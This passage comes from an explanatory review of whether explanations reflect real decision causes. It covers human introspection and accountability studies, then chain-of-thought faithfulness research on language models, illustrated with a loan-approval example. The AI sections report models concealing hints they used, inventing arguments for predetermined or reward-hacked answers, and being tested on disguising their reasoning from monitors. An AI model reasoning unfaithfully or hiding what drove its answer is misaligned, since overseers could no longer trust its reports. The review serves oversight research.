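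Many of the explanations were so general that they could have applied to either face, so we can't conclude that three quarters of them were invented. Participants could also have had real reasons for their choices but missed the swap because they trusted the experimenter and had no cause to look closely. They were making quick decisions about strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. Fear of speaking up probably doesn't explain the result, since Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled it out.

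The finding that people often fail to notice swaps has replicated well. The Lund group repeated the experiment with 80 more people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. In the group's later test with the taste and smell of products in a shop, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple for bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half the time. A separate team in France used the original photographs, and its participants detected 33% of the swaps.

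### Better questions

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the Lund experiment with 30 students to find out whether people had lost the memory of their choice or just hadn't tried to recall it. Each student had three choices swapped. After two of them, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other one, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student at length about how they had chosen.

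The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment when the two photographs appeared and describe what happened next, but never asked "why". If the student said "First I look at the face on my right", the interviewer would ask what they looked at first, and how. Whenever the student drifted into general explanations, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. The questions were supposed to contain no suggestions about the faces or the reasons.

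Students detected the swap in 20 of 25 cases (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without them. This is surprising because the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, giving the students much longer to forget the face.

Most of those 20 detections came later, when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd or when they revealed the trick. The difference is still large if we count only the students who detected the trick as soon as they turned the photograph over, who were 8 of 25 with the interview and 5 of 48 without it.

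The study has other weaknesses. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have revealed this unintentionally. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using a second person who didn't know, but decided this would change the conditions of the trick. The number of cases also varies slightly within the paper, which elsewhere gives 24 interviews and 46 ordinary reports. Finally, the interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the faces, so we can't tell whether the style of questioning helped or whether any equally long effort to remember would have worked.

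The most important limitation is that people can notice a swap without knowing the reasons for their choice. The interviews produced much richer accounts, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. Students described zooming in on a mouth, or laying one face over the other in their mind like tracing paper. Petitmengin and colleagues take the better detection as strong support for these descriptions. It suggests that the students remembered the faces, but a shopper could remember every pair of stockings in detail and still not know that position had influenced which pair they chose. The researchers suggest comparing the descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a more direct check.

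The experiment does support a modest claim about revision. An account someone gives after a decision can contain real information that an ordinary answer would have left out, if they still remember it and somebody helps them recall it.

### Better than an outsider

The best recent evidence that people know their own reasons comes from studies of choices with many considerations. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each attribute.

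The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. In the simplest version, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on an attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives it. The best estimates of w are the ones that best account for all 100 choices. Many people take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, so the researchers also fitted models of these.

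The average correlation between the weights people reported and the estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. When Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

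About half the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people.

Morris and colleagues also ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for guessing the weights accurately. The outsiders' average correlation was lower than that of the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is evidence against the idea that people only apply general theories to themselves, since the outsiders could also apply such theories and had seen all the choices.

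Differences in design may explain why these results differ from those of the stockings study. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for people, and nearly all of them were sensible things to care about, so nobody had to discover an unexpected cause like position. The researchers also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked about a pattern across 100 choices rather than the reason for one. A loan officer might therefore be able to say quite accurately that they generally care more about debt than savings, but not know why they refused a particular applicant, or that a name on the form had affected them.

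### Can a made-up reason be useful?

Even a false explanation might improve the next decision. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) starts from the premise that people often act from habit, instinct and social norms rather than reasoning. These influences can contain useful information that the person has never put into words. People can turn some of it into a form they can reason with by inventing beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopting them. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction" because it can improve later reasoning even though no reasoning produced the action.

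Suppose a new loan officer copies a senior colleague's habit of refusing anyone who has changed banks three times in a year. When asked why, the officer says such people are often hiding debts. The officer had never thought this before and was really just imitating the colleague. But the colleague may have developed the habit because loans to such people often weren't repaid. If so, the invented reason could be true of the applicants. The officer can now look for hidden debts directly, and approve someone who changed banks for an innocent reason.

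The argument holds only if the habit is a good one. If the colleague disliked a particular neighbourhood, the officer who copies the refusals may come up with a respectable reason for them, believe it and apply it to more people. One of the 26 commentaries published with the article made a broader version of this objection. According to the commentary, rationalization might bring out intuitions that people couldn't otherwise reach, but Cushman went too far in arguing that it's mostly right on average. Even if evolution favoured rationalization, it could work badly in many of the situations that matter today.

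Other commentators doubted the function Cushman proposed. One group suggested that rationalization is useful mainly because it makes people more predictable and so more attractive to cooperate with. On that view, an officer who gives a reason makes something like a public commitment, and colleagues can expect the officer to act on it next time. Another group thought Cushman had neglected the role of other people.

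In a reply, *Rationalization as representational exchange*, Cushman (2020) distinguishes rationalization from motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want. The two have different functions and consequences, but an overseer reading an explanation may not be able to tell which produced it. Even on the favourable account, the explanation is wrong about why the officer refused this applicant. Cushman's argument is a reason to have officers think about their decisions for their own benefit, but not a reason to treat what they write as a record of why they made them.

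### Before and after committing to a view

An explanation also depends on when a person starts working on it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew that the other participant was liberal, some knew that the participant was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the participant's views.

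Everyone wrote down their private thoughts on each issue. Half did so before marking their position on a scale, and half afterwards. The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Somebody who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed would get a 1. Somebody torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would get a 3. These were the average scores:

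| Who they expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Before people took a position, expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know made their thoughts more complex. They seem to have anticipated objections because they couldn't tell which ones would come up. After they had taken a position, the same expectation made their thoughts simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. The differences are a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale, but the one in the second row is large compared with the others.

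This happened only when people had committed to a position and expected to have to defend it. People who expected to answer to nobody wrote thoughts of about the same complexity before and after taking a position.

When people knew the views of the person they expected to meet, many shifted their own views toward them. On a scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was 5.49 for those expecting to meet a liberal, 4.37 for those expecting to meet a conservative, and 4.80 for those expecting to meet nobody. They shifted only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that the manager likes refusals might refuse more people and have sincere reasons for it.

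The experiment suggests that an explanation written after a commitment will contain fewer doubts than the person would have written down earlier. It doesn't show that complex thoughts were more accurate, or that they described what had caused a person's opinion. It also didn't test what happens when people are unexpectedly asked to justify a position they have already taken, because all the participants who had to justify themselves knew this beforehand.

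### When having to justify a decision helps

Knowing that they will have to give reasons for a decision can reduce people's bias, have no effect or make it worse, according to Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

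Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, say that people should be told they will have to justify their judgement before they see the evidence. They describe a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, using a legal decision, in which people who expected to justify their judgement remembered the evidence better and did not give too much weight to what they read first.

Judges generally know before they hear a case that they'll have to give reasons, but they may not write them until they have decided. If they respond as Tetlock's participants did, expecting to give reasons could make them weigh the evidence more carefully, but their written opinions could still leave out some of their doubts. A judge who knew a higher court's view might also move towards it. These predictions come from experiments on people who expected to justify themselves, and they don't settle whether writing an opinion makes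 a judge less biased.

Even with good timing, accountability can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to make predictions about people, such as a student's grades. Participants learned how many hours the student studied each week, which was useful, and some also learned irrelevant facts, such as how often the student played tennis. People tend to make less extreme predictions when they receive irrelevant facts, as though these diluted the useful ones. This effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions. They tried to take everything into account, but were no better at recognising what mattered. A loan officer could easily make the same mistake with a file full of irrelevant details.

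The pressure to defend a decision can affect later decisions as well as the explanation. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment in which people managed a failing policy. Those with little job security and a sceptical board were the most likely to put more money into it.

Some organisations try to avoid this by judging people on how they reach decisions rather than on the results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, see advantages in this approach, since it is unfair to blame people for events they couldn't have predicted. But they report a worry that it can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Loan officers would then learn to write explanations that sound careful. Checking their decisions against what happened to the loans would make that harder to get away with.

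### When someone revises their reasons

None of these experiments asked people to write an explanation and then revise it while the decision stood, so they are only indirect evidence about revision. The circumstances of the revision probably matter a lot. Suppose a compliance officer returns a refusal letter to the loan officer who wrote it and asks for a stronger explanation. The loan officer has already committed to the refusal and now has to defend it, so the new version will probably contain more arguments for refusing but no more of the loan officer's doubts.

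The compliance officer might learn more by keeping the letter out of sight and asking the loan officer to go back through the file and describe, in order, what they noticed. The loan officer might then remember seeing the address before the income figures and feeling wary from then on. That would be worth investigating, although it wouldn't prove that the address decided the case.

Even careful questioning is unlikely to reveal an influence that the loan officer never noticed. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing the choices of many shoppers. A bank would likewise have to compare many decisions to find out whether an officer refuses more people at the end of the day.

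The compliance officer also has to avoid suggesting an answer. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

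## Is an explanation written before the answer more trustworthy?

People who had already taken a position and expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts about it than people who hadn't yet taken one. So it seems sensible to ask for reasons before there is a position to defend. At the bank, the model would write a chain of thought about each application before approving or refusing it.

Writing the explanation first has an advantage, because the explanation can then affect the answer. But a refusal might already be fixed before the model writes the first word, and an overseer who reads the explanation and then the answer couldn't tell.

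### The case for putting the explanation first

A model may be unable to reach the right answer to a hard problem without writing out its work. It does a limited amount of computation for each word piece it produces, so it has to work through a long calculation in the text, much as a person needs paper for long division.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose three tasks like this: rearranging a string of ones and zeros so that it alternates, calculating dates and business days, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. A small Qwen model got 15–18% of the answers right without a chain of thought and 92.5–100% with one. If a model depends this much on its written reasoning, a reader of that reasoning sees part of the work, and a serious flaw has a good chance of showing up there.

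A model could still make its explanation less trustworthy by disguising its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tests whether models can do this. Each of the 13,000-plus tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a science question while reasoning only in lower-case letters, or without using certain words related to the problem.

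The 13 models in the test rarely followed the instruction. Their scores, meaning the share of reasoning texts that followed it, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and further training reduced that control. One model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

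A post-hoc explanation has no such protection. It is ordinary output, which models readily rewrite on request, as they did in Wang and Atanasova's experiment.

This is the best argument for asking for the explanation first, but it has limits. OpenAI acknowledges that writing in lower case is only a stand-in for hiding a motive. It also doesn't know why models have so little control over their reasoning, or whether that will stay true of more capable models. And a model doesn't need any such control to leave something out, since the post code could affect a refusal without ever coming up in the text.

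### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't necessarily cause the answer, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) pointed out. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside models just before they began to reason.

They tested five small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon.

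They then built a probe, which is a simple test for whether some information is present in the activations. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result w is a direction in the space of activations that points from "no" towards "yes". For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, so a higher score predicts "yes". The researchers measured the probe's success by its AUC, the probability that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

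They also tried removing the reasoning, by replacing it with an ellipsis, and swapping it for a version with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | AUC of probe | Answer changed when reasoning removed | Answer changed when reasoning swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
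| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe predicted the answers to the anachronism and social questions almost perfectly before the model had written anything. Reasoning barely affected accuracy on those tasks, and removing it almost never changed the answer. Answers to the logic questions were the hardest to predict, and reasoning helped most there, so the model probably made more of the decision while writing its reasoning. The other four models showed a similar contrast between logic and the other tasks.

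A probe can predict a model's answer well even when the model's reasoning could still change that answer. On the sports questions, the answers were highly predictable in advance, but half of the 50 that the researchers tested changed when they removed the reasoning. Even on anachronisms, where the model didn't need its reasoning, it usually followed a misleading version of it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model forms an answer early but can still change it.

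### Steering the model to another answer

To find out whether the direction w affected the answer or only predicted it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every step after the prompt:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They applied this to questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

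Pushing along w often flipped the answer, and more often than random pushes did in every combination of model and task. Random pushes also had a considerable effect, but their flip rate tended to level off at about half, as we'd expect if a hard enough push damages the model until it guesses. The difference was largest in the larger models, whose answers were flipped less often by random pushes.

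The steered models still wrote reasoning, and another model classified it by whether it contained false statements and whether the conclusion followed. Three kinds of failure came up:

- **Confabulation.** The model makes up a fact that supports the wrong answer. In one case, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then reasoned correctly from there.
- **Non-entailment.** The facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow. Told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, a model repeated this and then called the statement that limes are the cheapest implausible.
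- **Hallucination.** The facts are wrong and the conclusion doesn't follow from them either.

An overseer can catch non-entailment just by reading carefully. Confabulation is more dangerous because the argument is valid, so an overseer who doesn't know the facts will find nothing wrong with it.

In a random sample of 200 of these texts, about 24% were confabulations, 20% were non-entailments and 54% were hallucinations. The high share of hallucinations weakens the result, because a damaged model would also hallucinate, and hallucinations became more common as the push got stronger. The confabulations are better evidence, since a model has to reason fairly well to produce a falsehood that supports its conclusion.

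Another weakness is that the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have tilted the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, without changing any decision made before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have edited an earlier decision. They suggest stopping the push just before the final answer, which would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Their results may not apply to models trained to reason at length, either. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly worked. Perhaps such models reach their answers while writing out their reasoning, or perhaps this way of steering doesn't suit them.

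There is also reason to expect some post-hoc reasoning from a good model. If a model is confident of the right answer and then makes a mistake in its written reasoning, it does better to ignore the mistake and give its original answer. Training that rewards correct answers therefore encourages the model to override its own text, which helps the user but makes the text a less reliable account of the decision.

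### The same answer to opposite questions

Models also argue for predetermined answers when nobody steers them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no.

Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no in one response, because "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 responses to each question, the model answered no 99% of the time to the river question and 63% of the time to the reverse.

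An overseer who saw only one of the two arguments might accept it. Together, they suggest that the model was inclined to answer no and produced whatever argument supported that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

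- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gave the wrong answer.

The highest rate was 13.49%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, so we can't infer from these figures how often the newest ones do it. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for much longer raised its rate slightly, because it invented reasons for answers to questions that it had previously declined to answer.

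The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model remembers. If it recalls different release dates for a film depending on whether the film comes first or second in the question, it can reason honestly both times and still contradict itself. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument didn't, so differences in memory could explain many of the unfaithful pairs. But they can't explain the 18% in which the model used the same facts and changed only its argument. The researchers also found that models' internal activations partly encoded the leaning before any reasoning began.

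Ambiguous questions could also inflate the rates. Stricter filtering of the questions cut the range from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%, and the researchers estimate that around 2% ambiguity remains. That is too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, but it could easily account for the few pairs from the best models.

Written reasoning can also hide a gap when the answer is right. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled that step obviously invalid. The final answer was correct, so something other than the stated argument must have led to it.

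### Hints that models use but don't mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that became a standard test of chains of thought. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

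Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning for hard maths and coding problems at first made it more likely to admit when it had used a hint, but the rate of admission levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further test, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, and in most versions of the test they admitted it less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

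A model can easily use these hints without mentioning them, though, because copying an answer takes almost no computation and doesn't require written reasoning. Anthropic notes that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model may have to mention its real reasoning.

Later models mention hints more often, at least in a similar test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

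Some of this apparent progress comes from the test. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests this is because the hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the version of R1 may have changed. Scores also depend heavily on the judging method. A second method applied to the same texts gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for one Qwen model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

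How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints from an unauthorised source 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the hinted answer before 35.5% of the time. These models were worse at disclosing ordinary social pressure than the use of stolen answer keys, which an overseer might worry about most.

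Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final reply a user would see. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its replies. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have been too short to mention anything. Either way, an overseer who receives only the reply loses much of the benefit of the model reasoning first.

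### When the text decides but leaves out the cause

Even if the answer depends entirely on the reasoning, the reasoning can omit what mattered most. If x is the application, e the explanation and y the answer, then in explain-then-predict

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) × p(y | x, e)

where the sum covers every explanation the model might write. The applicant's post code is part of x, and it can affect the result through either factor. It can influence the answer after the model has written its reasons, which is what happens when the model ignores its own text. Or it can influence which reasons the model writes.

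Suppose the model writes either a cautious paragraph about debt or a favourable one. It refuses 90% of applicants after a cautious paragraph and 10% after a favourable one, whatever the post code. But it writes the cautious paragraph for 60% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 40% from another, although their finances are the same. The refusal rates are

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

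The post code makes a difference of 16 percentage points, but the explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation is still causally faithful, because it determines the decision, and every sentence in it may be true.

This may be what happened in the loan experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4 weighed the same debt ratio differently when only the applicant's religion changed. Writing the explanation first does not prevent this, so the bank would still need to compare or rerun applications.

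### Diagnosing post-hoc reasoning

The 2023 study of chains of thought measured post-hoc reasoning by cutting the text off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the rest of the text probably didn't contribute to it.

Liu and colleagues developed three measures along these lines. Each one compares the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning with the probability after some change to that reasoning. Necessity is the measure designed to detect post-hoc reasoning. It uses the probability of the same answer when the model has to respond without any reasoning:

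necessity = (log p_orig − log p_none) / −(log p_orig + log p_none)

Necessity is 0 if removing the reasoning doesn't change the probability of the answer, and close to 1 if it makes the answer much less likely. For example, if the probability falls from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91.

The other two measures have the same form. Paraphrasability tests whether the answer survives when another model rewords the reasoning. Substantivity tests whether the answer becomes less likely when reasoning about an unrelated problem replaces the original. Together, they should separate post-hoc reasoning from two other problems. In encoded reasoning, the text works as a private code. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the time it spends writing to compute the answer, but the words themselves don't matter. These are the expected results:

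| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-weight model to have each problem, using 5,000 examples per task. For the post-hoc version, the prompt included the correct answer, and the model learned to write out the full working anyway. They tracked how far each version's scores moved from the original model's using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

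On all three tasks, necessity separated the post-hoc model from the healthy one more clearly as training went on. Paraphrasability distinguished the encoded model, and substantivity distinguished the internalised one, but the signal for encoded reasoning was strongest early in training and later faded on one task. These are differences between averages over many questions, so an overseer can't use them to work out how often the measures would be wrong about a single answer.

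The test of whether the reasoning was necessary was also easier than a real case. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so the model only had to copy it. The bank's model would not have a refusal in its prompt. Any leaning toward refusal would come from its training and the application, and might be weaker or more variable.

The measure also reacts strongly to small changes in probability when a model is very confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 95%, the necessity score is 0.67, although the model hardly needed the reasoning. A score therefore means little without a healthy model to compare it with, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original model might not be healthy either.

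A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because even a post-hoc explanation can be correct. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when the model had a strong prior belief, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. If this pattern is general, an overseer who investigated only the answers that didn't need reasoning would miss many unfaithful explanations.

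### Comparing the two orders

Siegel and colleagues ran each of 75 models with the explanation before the answer and with the explanation after it. When the explanation came first, models tended to give their chosen answer a higher probability, and inserted words were less likely to shift the probabilities by a moderate amount.

For example, the model Yi-1.5-9B-Chat judged whether a sentence about three people in costume playing instruments implied that they were playing music. It wrote its explanation first, then gave "entailment" a probability of 100%. When the researchers changed "music" to "heartwarming music", it wrote that the text didn't describe the music as heartwarming, then gave "neutral" a probability of 100%. The second explanation correctly identified the word that changed the answer.

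The model is more confident because it has just read an argument for its answer, so the extra confidence isn't a sign that the answer is better. Suppose the bank sends a refusal to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. If the bank then starts asking the model for an explanation before the decision, fewer refusals may reach the reviewer, even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

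The finding that more capable models give more faithful explanations comes from averaging over explanations written before and after the answer, so it doesn't favour either order. The measures used, including the phi-CCT and F-AUROC, also don't check whether the answer depended on the explanation, which is the main thing writing the explanation first is meant to ensure.

### When coming first adds evidence

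An explanation written before the answer is more useful to an overseer when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. The bank can test this by having the model decide a sample of applications without writing any reasoning. If the decisions are the same, the overseer has little reason to trust the explanation just because it came first.

Loan decisions may well fail this test. Deciding whether an applicant looks risky is probably more like the social judgements in Cox and colleagues' experiment, which the models made before they started writing, than like counting business days. Unfortunately, overseers worry most about bias in quick judgements like these. A chain of thought is more informative when the model has to work out a repayment schedule from dozens of transactions.

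The decision also has to depend on what the text says. If the overseer changes a figure in the reasoning and the decision changes accordingly, the model was using what it wrote. If the decision stays the same even when the overseer swaps in reasoning about a different applicant, the model wasn't using the text. The bank could enforce this dependence by giving only the explanation to a second model that makes the decision, as in the strict version of explain-then-predict. The second model couldn't respond to a post code that the text left out, but the post code could still have affected what the first model wrote.

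The overseer needs the original, unedited reasoning, and the model shouldn't have been trained to make that reasoning look good. OpenAI says it avoids training the chains of thought of its most advanced models in this way, and warns that such training could make the reasoning harder to monitor even if models have little deliberate control over it.

Even under these conditions, a chain of thought is better for finding faults than for ruling them out, as Arcuschin and colleagues argue. If the model writes that it is refusing someone because of their neighbourhood, or gets the debt ratio wrong, the compliance officer has good reason to reopen the case. If the reasoning looks sound, the officer still has to change the postcode and run the application again.

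## Do overseers judge better with a rewritten explanation?

An explanation might help a compliance officer judge whether a refusal is right even if it doesn't describe what produced the refusal. For example, a clear list of the applicant's debts could help the officer notice that the model counted one twice. But the officer can err by accepting a bad refusal or by rejecting a good one, so an experiment has to count both errors. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes people trust the system more will look helpful whenever the system is right.

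### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but only the explanation made them more confident.

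In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. One saw only the answers, and the other three each also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each option. When the AI was wrong, students who saw the written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities.

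The revised version of the paper reports that the differences across the four AI groups weren't significant (p = .055), although this one looks large (13 of 80 errors against 30 of 80). The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either. The written explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group, so Claude's mistakes may just have been harder to spot.

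The result reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten:

| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
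| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with the AI-written explanation did better than the AI, although they missed more than half of its errors. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single form of support works everywhere, but they can't say which difference between the tasks mattered. Written explanations may suit verbal logic better than shapes, and the LSAT task used a newer model, which often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

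The prompts differed too. For the puzzles, the model explained only the option it picked as best, but for the LSAT it commented on all four. Those comments let a reader compare the options, which may be partly why the LSAT explanations helped.

### Arguing for one side or both

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that argue both for and against an answer. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. The questions were too hard for most participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. For two of the five groups of participants, a different model wrote a post-hoc explanation that either defended the answer or gave arguments on both sides.

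The last column below follows from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Original reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 53% to 47%, amounts to about six judgements. People who saw the original reasoning were also just as accurate overall, at 60.4%, so Palod and colleagues overstate the result when they say that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

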